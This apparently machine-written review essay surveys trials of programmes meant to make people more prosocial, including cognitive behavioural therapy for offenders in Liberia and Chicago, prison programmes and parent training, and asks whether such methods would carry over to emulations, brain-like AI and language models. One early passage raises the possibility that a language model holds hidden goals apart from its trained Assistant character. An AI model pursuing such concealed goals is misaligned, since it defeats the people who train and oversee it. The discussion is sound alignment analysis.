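# Making people more prosocial: what works, how reliably, and whether the methods would carry over to human-like AI

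## What is being changed, how change is measured, and what counts as human-like AI

Prosocial behaviour helps other people or respects their interests, while antisocial behaviour harms them or breaks the rules that protect them. Parents, schools, courts, clinics and prisons all try to get the people in their charge to behave more prosocially and less antisocially, using methods such as praise, lessons, therapy, medication and confinement. Researchers have tested many of these methods, some in large experiments, and the results give a fair picture of how much people change and how often they stay the same.

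Those results also matter for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend and without doing harm. Some existing or proposed AI systems resemble humans closely enough that methods for improving people might work on them too. How promising this is depends on how well the methods work on humans, and that depends on what researchers count as a change.

### Acts and dispositions

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations. A person's acts can change while the disposition stays the same. For example, a boy may leave a smaller classmate alone because a teacher is watching, then hit him on the way home. Supervision and punishment can do a lot of good by changing acts in this way while they last, whereas therapy and upbringing usually aim to change the disposition. Researchers cannot observe a disposition directly, so they infer it from acts,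 preferably many acts in different places, including some when the person believes nobody will find out.

Doing less harm also differs from caring more about others. A man can stop robbing people because he has a job and a baby and is tired of prison, without feeling any warmer towards strangers. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* adopts a broad definition of prosocial behaviour from social psychology, covering acts that a society or social group regards as generally beneficial to other people. These include cooperation for mutual gain as well as one-way help such as giving to charity. Under this definition, less crime does not necessarily mean more prosocial behaviour.

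The evidence on how closely prosocial and antisocial behaviour are related is mixed. *Altruism and Antisocial Behavior* (Krueger and colleagues, 2001) found that altruism and antisocial behaviour were uncorrelated. *A Bi-Dimensional Taxonomy of Social Responsivity in Middle Childhood* found a similar result in the laboratory. It measured prosociality by how often a child threw the ball to a player whom others had left out of a game, and aggression by how long a blast of noise the child gave after receiving an unfriendly comment. The correlation was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In contrast, *Normative data and psychometric properties of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire*, a survey of Japanese schoolchildren, found a negative correlation between prosocial behaviour and conduct problems of 0.32 when parents rated the children (about 24,500 children) and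 0.50 when teachers did (about 8,000).

The raters may account for part of that gap, since a teacher who likes a child tends to rate the child higher on everything. But even with a correlation of 0.50, one trait explains only a quarter of the variation between children in the other. A programme that halves violence may therefore not make people more generous, or vice versa.

### What the usual measures miss

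Most trials with offenders measure recidivism, a new offence after a conviction or release, usually by counting rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison. These records cost little to obtain and do not depend on the offender's candour, but they measure offending only indirectly. A reconviction requires someone to report the crime, the police to record it and find a suspect, and a court to convict. *The Self-Report Method for Measuring Delinquency and Crime* (Thornberry and Krohn, 2000) cites the criminologist Thorsten Sellin's rule that a crime figure loses value with each such step. It also describes a 1946 study of caseworkers' notes on boys who had come before a juvenile court, which found that fewer than 1.5% of the violations in the notes had led to an official complaint.

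*Scaling Up From Convictions to Self-Reported Offending* (Theobald, Farrington and colleagues, 2014) gives a more recent estimate, based on interviews and criminal records of 506 Pittsburgh boys followed from age 13 to 24. The boys reported 22 offences for every conviction. A boy who admitted offending had a 54% chance of a conviction. The chance was higher for African-American boys than for white boys, which Theobald and colleagues think probably reflects exposure to risk factors.

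In an experiment, these gaps need not bias the comparison, because police habits affect the treated and untreated groups alike, but they do when the programme itself changes the chance of getting caught. Closer supervision uncovers more offences, for example, while offenders who learn to think before they act may plan their crimes better and be caught less often.

The obvious alternative is to ask people what they have done. In 1943 Austin Porterfield asked 337 college students whether they had committed any of 55 offences that had brought juveniles before a Texas court. Every student admitted to at least one, though few had ever had contact with the authorities. The early questionnaires that followed asked mostly about trivial offences. One influential scale had no item on violence, and its most serious theft involved goods worth less than two dollars. Later versions added serious crimes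 and let people say how many offences they had committed, and Thornberry and Krohn judge the method acceptable for most research. It is harder to rely on in a trial of moral improvement, because someone who has just spent ten weeks learning that lying and hitting are wrong knows which answers the questioner hopes for.

Researchers studying children mostly rely on reports from parents and teachers, who often disagree. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* cites a meta-analysis of 341 studies in which the average correlation between two informants' reports on the same child was 0.28, and 0.30 for outward behaviour such as aggression. Informants disagree partly because children behave differently at home and at school, and partly because of bias, which matters most when the rater knows who got the treatment. In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep everyone "blind",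 meaning that they don't know who got the drug. Parents who attend parenting classes know they got the treatment, and as the European ADHD Guidelines Group points out in *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*, they often supply the main outcome measure.

van der Oord, Dekkers and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of evaluating ADHD parenting interventions*, describe what happened when the Group compared the two kinds of rater in trials of behavioural treatment, mainly parent training, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. On the symptoms of the disorder, the people closest to the treatment saw a moderate improvement, 0.36 of a standard deviation (a unit explained below), and raters who probably did not know who had received it saw none. On general behaviour problems, which are closer to the subject here, the two kinds of rater gave similar answers. Nor does a blind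 rater settle every dispute. Many of the blind ratings came from classrooms, where training for parents might have little effect, or from a single short visit by a stranger, which a child can easily behave through.

Economists prefer to watch people make decisions about real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and chooses how much to give another, who has no say. The ultimatum game lets the other player refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. In a trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. In a public goods game, everyone chooses how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) report that 34 of 52 papers built on such games in leading economics journals connected them with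 life outside the laboratory, but they still call whether the games generalise a largely unresolved issue.

The limited evidence suggests that behaviour in these games is a poor guide to behaviour outside them. In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) gave the same participants several games and several everyday opportunities to help, and found that behaviour in the games explained the helping poorly. Across earlier studies, they found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in games and behaviour outside them, which means that the games explained about 2% of the differences in how people behaved elsewhere.

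Economic games predict behaviour better when they more closely resemble the real situation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, paid students €15 in small notes and coins and sent them across a square where a woman with a bucket was collecting for charity. A basic dictator game predicted little of what the students gave her. The correlation rose sharply as the experimenters made the recipient someone in real need, had the players earn their money and brought the two sides face to face. Those changes did not help predict whether the same students would later follow an emailed link about volunteering, so even closely related kinds of helping need not be correlated.

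It is also unclear whether giving in these games reflects kindness. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* found that polite people (those who respect others and keep to norms) gave more away, while compassion made no difference when the money was real. In *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026) drew on 22 studies and found a correlation of 0.27 between how much people said they helped others and how much they shared in the dictator game. They also cite evidence that the same person plays differently from one occasion to the next. The correlation between two sessions was around 0.6 after six weeks in one study and 0.36 after four months in another. The games are therefore reliable enough for comparing the averages of large groups, but far too unreliable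 for certifying that a particular person has become generous.

### Trials and the size of effects

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to a programme or a control group. With enough people, the two groups start out alike apart from chance differences, so the programme caused any later difference larger than chance would produce. Without random assignment, people who sign up for an anger course may improve simply because they had already decided to change.

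Not everyone who is offered a program attends it. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone who was offered the program with everyone who was not, whether or not they attended. This keeps the groups comparable, but the average includes people who were offered the program and never attended. If half of those offered the program attend, and the offer does nothing for the rest, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.1 means an effect of 0.2 on those who attended.

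A meta-analysis pools many trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The usual problem is the small-study effect, the tendency of small trials to report larger effects than big ones. Some small trials may really get better results, because staff can take more care with thirty clients than with thirty thousand. Selective publication produces the same pattern even when small trials work no better. A trial with 25 people in each group reaches conventional statistical significance only if the groups differ by more than half a standard deviation. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and journals publish only significant results, every published trial of that size will report an effect at least twice as large as the true one.

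Studies commonly report effects in two units. For scores on a scale, researchers divide the difference between the treated and untreated averages by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. This gives a standardised effect, written here as a number of SD. For events such as rearrest, they use the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 means the event was less common in the treated group.

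*Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios* gives the usual conversion, d = ln(OR) × √3/π, or ln(OR) × 0.551, where d is the standardised effect, OR the odds ratio and ln the natural logarithm. The conversion assumes that the event happens when an underlying tendency crosses a threshold. For an odds ratio of 0.72, the logarithm is −0.33 and d is about −0.18, so offending falls by 0.18 SD. If half of the control group reoffends, its odds of reoffending are 1, the treated group's odds are 0.72, and the treated rate is 0.72/1.72, or about 42%. The programme therefore prevents about one person in twelve from reoffending. With a control rate of 20%, the same odds ratio gives a treated rate of about 15%, and the programme prevents about one person in twenty-one from reoffending.

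| Odds ratio | Effect in SD | Rate if 50% of controls reoffend | Rate if 20% of controls reoffend | Chance that a random treated person does better than a random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 47% | 18% | 52% |
| 0.72 | 0.18 | 42% | 15% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 33% | 11% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 20% | 6% | 71% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. At 0.2 SD, which many researchers call small, the chance is 56%, against 50% for a programme that does nothing. An effect of that size may be well worth paying for across a whole prison system, but it is weak evidence that any particular graduate of the programme can be trusted.

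### Three meanings of "reliable"

Calling a method reliable may mean that it changes the average, that the change lasts, or that nearly every individual changes. A single good trial can show whether the average changes. Finding out whether the change lasts takes years of follow-up. Effects commonly shrink after the programme ends, which is called fade-out.

Trials are least able to show how much the treatment changed each individual. An average gain of 0.2 SD could mean that everyone improved by 0.2 SD, or that one person in five improved by a full SD and the rest didn't change. Some people may even have got worse. Each participant is in either the treated group or the control group, so researchers can't observe how the same person would have turned out in the other group.

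Alignment mostly concerns how individuals behave. A probation service that cuts reoffending from 50% to 42% has done well, but the developer of a very capable AI needs something closer to a guarantee, because a single system that goes wrong could do far more damage than a typical offender. Suppose that the worst acts come from the 1% of people at the far end of a bell curve. Shifting everybody by 0.2 SD reduces that 1% to about 0.6%. Reducing it to one in a million would take a shift of about 2.4 SD, twelve times as large, and bell curves are a poor guide that far out. Copying changes the problem somewhat, because a developer can test one AI at length and then run a million copies of it. The concern then shifts from a rare bad individual to a rare situation in which all the copies behave badly at once.

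### Three kinds of human-like AI

A whole brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which matches a system's outputs by running the same internal dynamics, from a simulation, which need only match the outputs. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and work on whole brains is still at the scale of worms, flies and young fish. Even so, the case for carrying over human methods is simplest for this kind of AI. If the copy is faithful, any attempt to persuade, train or calm it should have the same effect, or lack of effect, as it would have had on the original person.

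Brain-like AI would use the same kinds of learning and motivation algorithms as a human brain, without copying any one person. Its designers would have to supply the motives. One proposal is to work out the social drives, the inborn reactions such as sympathy and the wish to be liked from which human social motives develop, and build them into the machine, perhaps with a weaker desire for revenge. Upbringing alone would probably not be enough. People have raised chimpanzees in loving homes, and the chimpanzees still grew into strong, dangerous adults. The hope is that the right drives and the right experience would together produce kindness, as they often do in children. This hope is less secure than the one for emulations, because scientists do not yet understand the drives well and the resulting mind would differ from any human one in ways that are hard to foresee.

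Language models, unlike emulations and brain-like AI, already exist and are in wide use. A language model is an AI that developers first train to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train further to behave as an assistant. Its hardware and training have little in common with a brain and a childhood, so its likeness to people comes from the text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, during the first stage, and that the later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, developers should ask what sort of character would behave as each training example shows, much as a parent might. A child who is praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child who is praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete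 this account is, and in particular whether a model might have goals that do not belong to the character. Methods that work on people would have the most to offer if the model has no such goals.

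## Cognitive behavioural programmes for offenders and young men at risk

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) trains people to notice their automatic thoughts, question them and practise other responses. Therapists have long used it for depression and anxiety, and prisons, charities and city governments have adapted it for people who rob, fight and sell drugs. It is cheap, people without a psychology degree can deliver it, and researchers have tested it on thousands of offenders and boys at risk of offending. The results range from no effect to a fall in crime that lasted at least ten years.

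### How the method works

People commit a good deal of violence without deliberating. Deliberation takes effort, so people develop automatic responses to the situations they meet most often, and these usually serve them well. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) describes how these responses can fail boys in violent parts of Chicago. A boy who gives up his phone on the street without a fight may become known as an easy victim, so he learns to push back hard. When a teacher tells him to be quiet, he takes it as the same kind of challenge and pushes back there too.

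The first step is to teach people to notice their automatic thoughts. Becoming a Man, a programme for Chicago schoolboys, opens with an exercise in which one boy holds a ball and his partner has 30 seconds to get it. Almost all try to prise it out of the other boy's fist. The group leader points out that nobody asked for the ball. The boys reply that their partner would have refused, or would have thought them weak. The partners typically say they would have handed it over, since it's only a ball. The exercise shows the boys that they used force because of a false belief.

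The second step is to slow down and consider other ways to interpret the situation. In a related programme at Chicago's juvenile detention centre, youths who misbehaved had to write a "thinking report", and staff taught them to retell a quarrel as a camera would have recorded it.

According to the theory, insight alone has little effect, so the third step is practice. Participants start with simple tasks, repeat them, get praise for succeeding and move on to harder ones, partly in the sessions and partly as homework (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017, *Reducing Crime and Violence*). The new behaviour is supposed to change their thinking as much as their thinking changes their behaviour.

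Some programmes also try to change who the person thinks he is. The Liberian charity NEPI, which ran the programme that Blattman and his co-authors tested, assumed that its clients saw themselves as outcasts and therefore did not hold themselves to ordinary standards. Its facilitators, mostly former fighters or criminals, got the men to change their appearance and sent them to practise going into banks and supermarkets. Armies and gangs use similar techniques to change how recruits see themselves, and NEPI was trying to reverse that change.

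Most of this does not try to change a person's aims. Becoming a Man's counsellors never tell boys that fighting is wrong, because in some of their neighbourhoods a boy sometimes has to fight. They tell boys to make sure they fight only when they have to, and report that a few boys end up standing up for themselves more often. The method should therefore work best on people whose violence defeats their own purposes. A staff member at the detention centre told the researchers that about a fifth of the youths there would harm people if they were free, while the other four fifths would not be there if they could have ten minutes of their lives back. It is easy to see how CBT could help the second group, but less clear what it offers someone who robs people after thinking it over.

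### Ten years in Liberia

Blattman and his co-authors ran their experiment in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, a few years after the end of the civil wars. Recruiters went to drug-dealing spots, abandoned buildings and similar places and picked out about 10,000 men who looked likely to be involved in crime. They approached 1,500 of these men, and 999 joined. The participants were 25 on average, 38% had belonged to an armed group, and most stole or sold drugs part-time.

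The researchers held a public draw to decide who would be offered therapy. After the therapy ended, they held a second, surprise draw for $200 in cash, about three months' wages, which the winners could spend as they liked. This produced four groups, which were offered therapy alone, cash alone, both, or neither. For eight weeks, groups of 20 men met two facilitators three times a week for three to four hours, and on the days in between the facilitators visited the men at home or at work. Two thirds of the men attended most of the sessions. The therapy cost $189 per man, or $530 with the cash grant and administration.

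*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed up the same men about a decade later. Its main measure is an index of antisocial behaviour that combines drug selling, theft, fighting, carrying a weapon, arrests, aggression and abuse of a partner. The table gives the difference from the group that received neither therapy nor cash, in standard deviations, so a negative number means less antisocial behaviour. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the programme did nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

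| Group | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy alone | −0.25 (p = 0.005) | −0.08 (p = 0.36) | −0.20 (p = 0.059) |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 (p = 0.001) | −0.25 (p = 0.005) | −0.25 (p = 0.019) |
| Cash alone | −0.08 (p = 0.39) | +0.13 (p = 0.18) | −0.08 (p = 0.48) |

Hardly anyone expected the ten-year results in the last column. Before the ten-year survey, the researchers asked 88 scholars who had cited the one-year results for a forecast, and 30 replied. Almost all predicted that therapy alone would have no effect by then. For therapy and cash together, a third predicted no effect and the rest predicted a smaller effect than at one year. The average forecast was about a third of the one-year effect. The researchers had expected much the same.

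The paper's abstract wrongly describes the ten-year effect of therapy alone as "significantly greater" than the one-year effect. The p-value in the results tables is 0.41, and the body of the paper correctly calls the difference not significant. The 95% confidence intervals largely overlap, running from about −0.27 to +0.10 at one year and from about −0.41 to +0.01 at ten. The effect may have faded and come back, but the simpler explanation is that it stayed somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 SD throughout and the one-year estimate was low by chance. The evidence of a lasting effect is firmer for therapy plus cash.

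Theft accounts for much of the change. After ten years, men in the control group reported 1.8 thefts or robberies in the previous two weeks, and men who had been offered therapy, with or without cash, reported about one fewer. If the effect held steady between surveys, that adds up to at least 200 fewer crimes per man, at a cost of a few dollars per crime avoided. In the therapy-only group, abuse of partners barely changed, and neither did an index of identity and values, which covered attitudes to crime, prosocial behaviour and dressing like an ordinary member of society. Changing the men's identity had been one of the programme's main aims. Therapy also did not reduce deaths. More than a hundred of the men had died by the last survey, about a quarter of them violently. Most of the violent deaths were killings by mobs who took the men for thieves.

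The men in the control group also improved a great deal, from 5.7 reported thefts in two weeks at the start to 1.8 a year later. Blattman and colleagues think this is mostly because recruiters had found the men at a particularly bad time in their lives. Without a control group, the treated men's whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the programme.

The average effect seems to have come from a large change in a few of the men. Among the quarter of men with the worst behaviour at the start, therapy alone reduced the index after ten years by 0.91 SD, and therapy with cash reduced it by 1.25 SD. In the other three quarters, the effects were close to zero. The exact sizes are uncertain because that quarter is only about 250 men split between four groups. But the pattern is less likely to be due to chance, because the researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended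 on behaviour at the start, ran no other checks of this kind, and had found the same pattern after one year.

### Can the Liberian result be trusted?

All outcomes in the trial are self-reported, because Liberia keeps no usable records of crimes or arrests. To check whether therapy had only made the men less candid, the researchers picked 297 of them at the one-year stage and sent Liberian fieldworkers to spend several days getting to know them. The fieldworkers assessed 240 and, without seeing the survey answers, judged whether each man had recently smoked marijuana, stolen, gambled or been homeless. Their judgments matched the survey answers about 80% of the time, and the treated men did not under-report more than the others.

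That is better evidence than most trials have, though it cannot rule out a moderate bias. The check included so few men in each group that the therapy group could have under-reported theft by well over ten percentage points more than the control group without being detected. Nobody repeated the check at ten years. Blattman and colleagues also argue that if the men had been repeating their lessons, they would have shown the largest gains in what the sessions stressed most, such as values and self-control, but they did not. The men who received both therapy and cash became more patient, on a measure that included games for real money. I find it hard to see how a wish to please the interviewer would produce that pattern.

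A ten-year study also risks losing touch with participants, especially when they often have no address and use false names. The researchers interviewed 833 men, which is 93% of those not known to have died. Of the 63 others, 14 refused, 9 were abroad, 7 were in prison and 33 could not be found. Interviewers reached slightly fewer of the therapy-only men than of the controls, and slightly more of those who got both therapy and cash, but neither difference was significant. The results mostly held when the researchers filled in extreme values for the missing men.

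It is harder to explain why the cash helped. Most men put it into small businesses such as street trading, and a month later they were clearly better off. Within a year, theft, police seizures and illness had closed most of the businesses and the economic gain was gone, so higher earnings cannot explain why these men were still stealing less. The researchers' theory is that the cash let the men eat, pay for somewhere to sleep and dress decently for a few months without stealing, which gave them time to practise their new habits until they stuck. This fits the one-year results well but the ten-year results less well, because by then therapy with cash was only 0.05 SD ahead of therapy alone (p = 0.64).

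### Becoming a Man

Becoming a Man, which the Chicago charity Youth Guidance developed, requires much less of its participants. Boys skip a lesson once a week to spend an hour in a group of about eight with a counsellor. Heller and colleagues tested it with 2,740 boys in 2009–10 and another 2,064 in 2013–15. About half of the boys offered a place took it. Among those who did, arrests for violent crime fell by 45–50% during the programme and total arrests by 28–35%.

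In the 2009–10 trial, where the researchers could follow the boys for longer, the effect on arrests disappeared once the programme ended. But the boys who took part were six to nine percentage points more likely to graduate from high school, depending on how the researchers counted those who left the district. An hour a week of the programme therefore seems to have kept some boys out of trouble at an age when trouble has serious consequences, without making them less likely to offend later.

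Two more trials followed, and the results became less consistent. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) covers all four trials, which included 9,804 youths in total. The table shows intention-to-treat effects, averaged over the programme years for which the Crime Lab had data. School engagement combines grades, attendance and staying enrolled. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

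| Trial | Youths assigned | Violent-crime arrests per 100 boys a year | All arrests per 100 boys a year | School engagement (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 2,740 | −3.5* | −7.4 | +0.06* |
| 2013–15 | 2,064 | −2.4 | −7.0 | +0.03 |
| 2013–15, alongside maths tutoring | 2,633 | 0.0 | +4.8 | −0.01 |
| 2014–15, new intake | 2,367 | −1.0 | −4.1 | −0.05* |

The Crime Lab counts the first two trials as beneficial, the new intake as mixed and the trial alongside maths tutoring as neutral to harmful. The tutoring probably didn't cause the harmful result, because boys were assigned to it by a separate draw and both groups in the comparison included tutored boys. The result is hard to explain because this trial ran in the same city and years as one of the successful trials, with the same charity and curriculum. The two trials differ by about 12 arrests per 100 boys a year, with a standard error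 of about 5. Chance doesn't usually produce a gap that large, although picking the two most different trials out of four makes one easier to find.

Fewer boys in the later trials had a record at the start, but the evaluators found that neither differences between the boys nor the data on how well counsellors delivered the sessions seemed to explain the results. The schools in the tutoring trial may have been better organised and in safer areas, leaving the programme less to add, but that would explain a lack of effect better than it explains harm. Across all four trials combined, violent-crime arrests among participants fell by 19–37% depending on which year the Crime Lab counted, and only the larger figures were significant. The programme probably helps on average, but a head teacher considering it could not have predicted which of these results to expect.

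Heller and colleagues also tested whether the boys slowed down. They gave 490 boys from the 2013–15 trial $10 each and told them that a partner, who did not exist, had just taken $6 of it. Each boy could then take money from the partner. When they were free to answer at once, boys from Becoming a Man took about 80% longer to decide than boys from the control group, but they retaliated about as much, taking roughly $7. When everyone had to do a word puzzle before answering, the Becoming a Man boys took 90 cents more than the others. So the programme made the boys think for longer, as its theory predicts, but there was no sign that it made them more forgiving.

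### Men at risk of being shot, and teenagers drifting out of school

READI Chicago tried the method with a much higher-risk group, offering men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods an 18-month subsidised job together with group CBT. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive an offer or to a control group. More than a third had already been shot, and 98% had been arrested, on average more than 17 times. Over the next 20 months, the control group suffered 11 shootings or killings per 100 men. Despite the danger they faced, 55% of the men with an offer started the programme.

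Before seeing the results, the researchers chose one primary outcome, an index that gave equal weight to being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. The index fell by 0.05 SD among participants, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

The secondary outcomes are more encouraging. Participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, or 2.2 fewer per 100 men. The p-value is 0.05 alone and 0.13 after the usual correction for testing three outcomes. Arrests for other serious violence rose 11%, though that could easily be chance. Shootings cost society so much that even this uncertain reduction makes the programme look like good value, with $4 to $18 of benefit per dollar spent. A city might reasonably pay for it on that basis, but the results don't show that the men became less violent in general.

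The results also differed clearly by how the men came to the programme. Some were picked by an algorithm from police records, some came from prison or jail, and some were referred by outreach workers who knew the neighbourhood. In the outreach group, the primary index fell by 0.13 SD (p = 0.03 after correction), a comparison Bhatt and colleagues had planned in advance. The outreach workers often left out men they felt were not ready to change. This may be a hint that CBT needs some willingness to start with, although the fall came only from the men in this group whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk.

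Choose to Change, another Chicago programme, is for teenagers, including many who have stopped going to school. A mentor spends at least eight hours a week with each participant for six months, helps with practical problems such as food and transport, and joins them at group CBT sessions. The average participant attended nine sessions. Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues (2025), in *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention*, followed 2,074 youths for up to five years. After two years, the offer of a place had reduced the share of youths arrested by 6.3 percentage points (18%) and the share arrested for a violent crime by 23%. After four years, the share arrested was still 5 points (12%) lower. The total number of arrests did not fall significantly over any period, so the programme seems to have prevented some youths from being arrested at all, while others were arrested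 as often as before.

Abdul-Razzak and colleagues present the four-year result as a lasting change in behaviour, and they point out that the police stopped the treated youths just as often as the others. However, the effect may be less durable than it looks, because the measure counts everyone arrested at any time since the start. A gap that opened in the first two years can therefore persist even if the programme has no further effect. About 35% of the control group had been arrested after two years and 42% after four, against about 29% and 37% of those offered the programme. Roughly 7 in 100 controls and 8 in 100 of those offered the programme therefore had their first arrest of the study in years three and four. It is a real achievement that the programme spared some teenagers an arrest record during their riskiest years and that they did not catch up later, but there is little sign that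 it was still changing behaviour in the fourth year.

The same applies to the detention centre. Among youths who were placed in units with CBT and other reforms because of random assignment, the share who came back within 18 months of release fell by 16 percentage points, but the drop was already 13 points after two months. The Liberian survey is much stronger evidence of a lasting change because it was done ten years on and asked about the previous two weeks.

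### Programmes inside prisons

Most offenders who receive CBT get it in prison, where the results are poor. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 randomised trials of psychological programmes of all kinds, with 9,443 prisoners in seven countries. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.92). Without the trials that had fewer than 50 people in the treated group, it was 0.87 (0.68 to 1.11) and no longer significant. If half of the untreated prisoners reoffend, an odds ratio of 0.87 means that about 47% of the treated ones do.

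For CBT specifically, the six larger trials gave an odds ratio of 1.00, and only one found a significant reduction in reoffending. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.69 to 1.44, so either a useful or a harmful effect is still possible. Beaudry and colleagues rated only two of the 29 trials as having a low risk of bias. The largest trial, a Canadian study of cognitive skills training, assigned 4,072 men but had reoffending data for only about half of them.

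Prison services had come to expect a much larger effect. Older reviews reported that CBT cut reoffending by 20–30%, and many prison systems adopted it on that basis. Those reviews combined randomised trials with weaker, non-randomised studies. Some also included programmes outside prison, so part of the gap could be a real difference between settings. Even so, estimates of the effect have shrunk as researchers have selected the evidence more carefully.

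Therapeutic communities did better than other prison programmes. In these, prisoners, usually with drug problems, live together in a separate unit and take part in one another's treatment for months. Two large trials gave an odds ratio of 0.64 (0.46 to 0.91). Both offered voluntary aftercare following release, and Beaudry and colleagues suspect that this matters, because a course on thinking skills doesn't help people find a job or somewhere to live. In one trial, 42% of the men who went on to aftercare returned to prison, compared with 86% of those who did not. But the men chose whether to take part in aftercare, so this comparison has the same weakness as the older reviews.

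### Why some effects lasted

The risk-need-responsivity model, which dates from 1990, is the best-known theory of which programmes ought to work. Under this model, services should give the most help to the people most likely to reoffend, work on the changeable causes of their offending, such as drug use or criminal friends, and teach in a way that suits the learner. Studies report less reoffending with programmes that follow these principles, but Beaudry and colleagues note that most of these studies did not assign people at random.

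The randomised trials partly support the advice about risk. In Liberia, nearly all of the benefit went to the worst-behaved quarter of participants, and Choose to Change reduced violence most among youths who already had an arrest record or had dropped out of school. Some of this is to be expected, because people who commit few offences have little room to improve. But high risk is clearly not enough, because READI's participants were at greater risk than those in any of the other trials and it did not have the clearest success.

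The researchers themselves favour practice as the explanation. The Liberian men had 70 to 100 hours of sessions, plus visits at home and at work. The teenagers in Choose to Change had around 200 hours with a mentor who could rehearse the lessons with them when something went wrong. The boys in the first Becoming a Man trial attended about 13 one-hour sessions, and their arrests went back to normal when the sessions stopped. This explanation is plausible and consistent with CBT's theory. READI is again the exception, since it offered 18 months of work and therapy, although participants worked only 30% of the available hours on average. The programmes also differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show whether practice made the difference. The closest to a direct test is the cash in Liberia, if it did give the men more time to practise. After ten years, the men who had received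 it were doing about as well as those who had only had the therapy.

Some of the difference may come from how the trials measured crime. The Chicago trials counted arrests, while the Liberian trial relied mostly on what men said they had done. After ten years, Blattman and colleagues found no clear effect of therapy on arrests in Liberia. In the control group, 8.2% had been arrested in the previous two weeks, and the figure was about one percentage point lower among men who had therapy alone (p = 0.61), although those men reported half as many thefts as the control group.

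## Parenting, preschool, mentoring and school programmes

Most of the men in the Liberian trial had been stealing or selling drugs before it began. Programmes for children try to act before such habits form. Some train parents, some provide a teacher, nurse or mentor, and some add lessons to the school timetable. Several trials of these programmes have now run long enough to show whether improvements in children's behaviour last into adulthood.

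### How parent training works

Until the 1960s, therapists usually treated an aggressive child with play therapy, which looked for an inner conflict behind the behaviour. In *Have parenting programs for disruptive child behavior become less effective?*, Leijten, Melendez‐Torres and colleagues (2025) trace the alternative to researchers at the University of Oregon, who found that children improved quickly when adults changed how they responded. One of these researchers, Gerald Patterson, explained how parents and children can teach each other to fight.

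Suppose a mother tells her son to switch off a game. He whines, she insists, he screams, and she gives up. He learns that screaming gets him the game. She is rewarded too, because the noise stops when she backs down, so she is more likely to back down next time. On another evening she shouts until he obeys, which rewards her for shouting. Neither intends this, but both start the next quarrel more forcefully, and the cycle becomes harder to break.

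Parent training changes what parents and children each get from their interactions. Parents learn to praise ordinary good behaviour, which often goes unnoticed, and to stop rewarding whining and minor provocation with attention. They respond to hitting or outright refusal with a mild penalty every time, such as a few minutes of time-out or the loss of a privilege. Many programmes also ask parents to play games that the child chooses and leads, to repair a relationship that may have become mostly arguments.

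The method removes the rewards for aggression at home and does not depend on the child caring more about other people. If children at school still hand over their sweets when he hits them, he has little reason to stop hitting them there.

### Results of parent training

Leijten and colleagues pooled 244 randomised trials with 28,916 families in 36 countries, whose children were on average between 2 and 10 years old. Right after the programme, disruptive behaviour was 0.36 SD lower in the trained families than in the control families (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.42). A randomly chosen trained family therefore had about a 60% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen control family. The effect is twice the average in the pooled trials of prison programmes, and there is far more evidence for it.

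Reported effects shrank over the first few decades of trials and then levelled off. Research methods improved over time, with later trials having less risk of bias and more often giving the control group some help. But neither these changes nor any others that Leijten and colleagues measured accounted for the decline.

Most trials rely at least partly on parents' reports, which roughly matched blind ratings of general behaviour problems in the comparison by van der Oord and colleagues. But some trials have found improvement only at home. *Parent- and teacher-reported long-term effects of parent training on child conduct problems* followed 102 children whose families were using child protection or other support services. Parents reported better behaviour after a 19-week course in Incredible Years, one of the most widely used programmes. Teachers and daycare staff saw no effect at any point.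 A year later, the parents' reports no longer showed an effect either, partly because the control children had also improved.

Evidence on how long the benefits last is mixed. *Interventions for Young Children's Mental Health* surveyed 22 meta-analyses of parent training, several of which found that the gains were maintained at follow-up. But any lasting gains may be narrow. *Longer-Term Outcomes of the Incredible Years Parenting Intervention* looked for wider benefits two and a half years after the programme and found no effect on children's friendships, emotional problems, hyperactivity or use of services.

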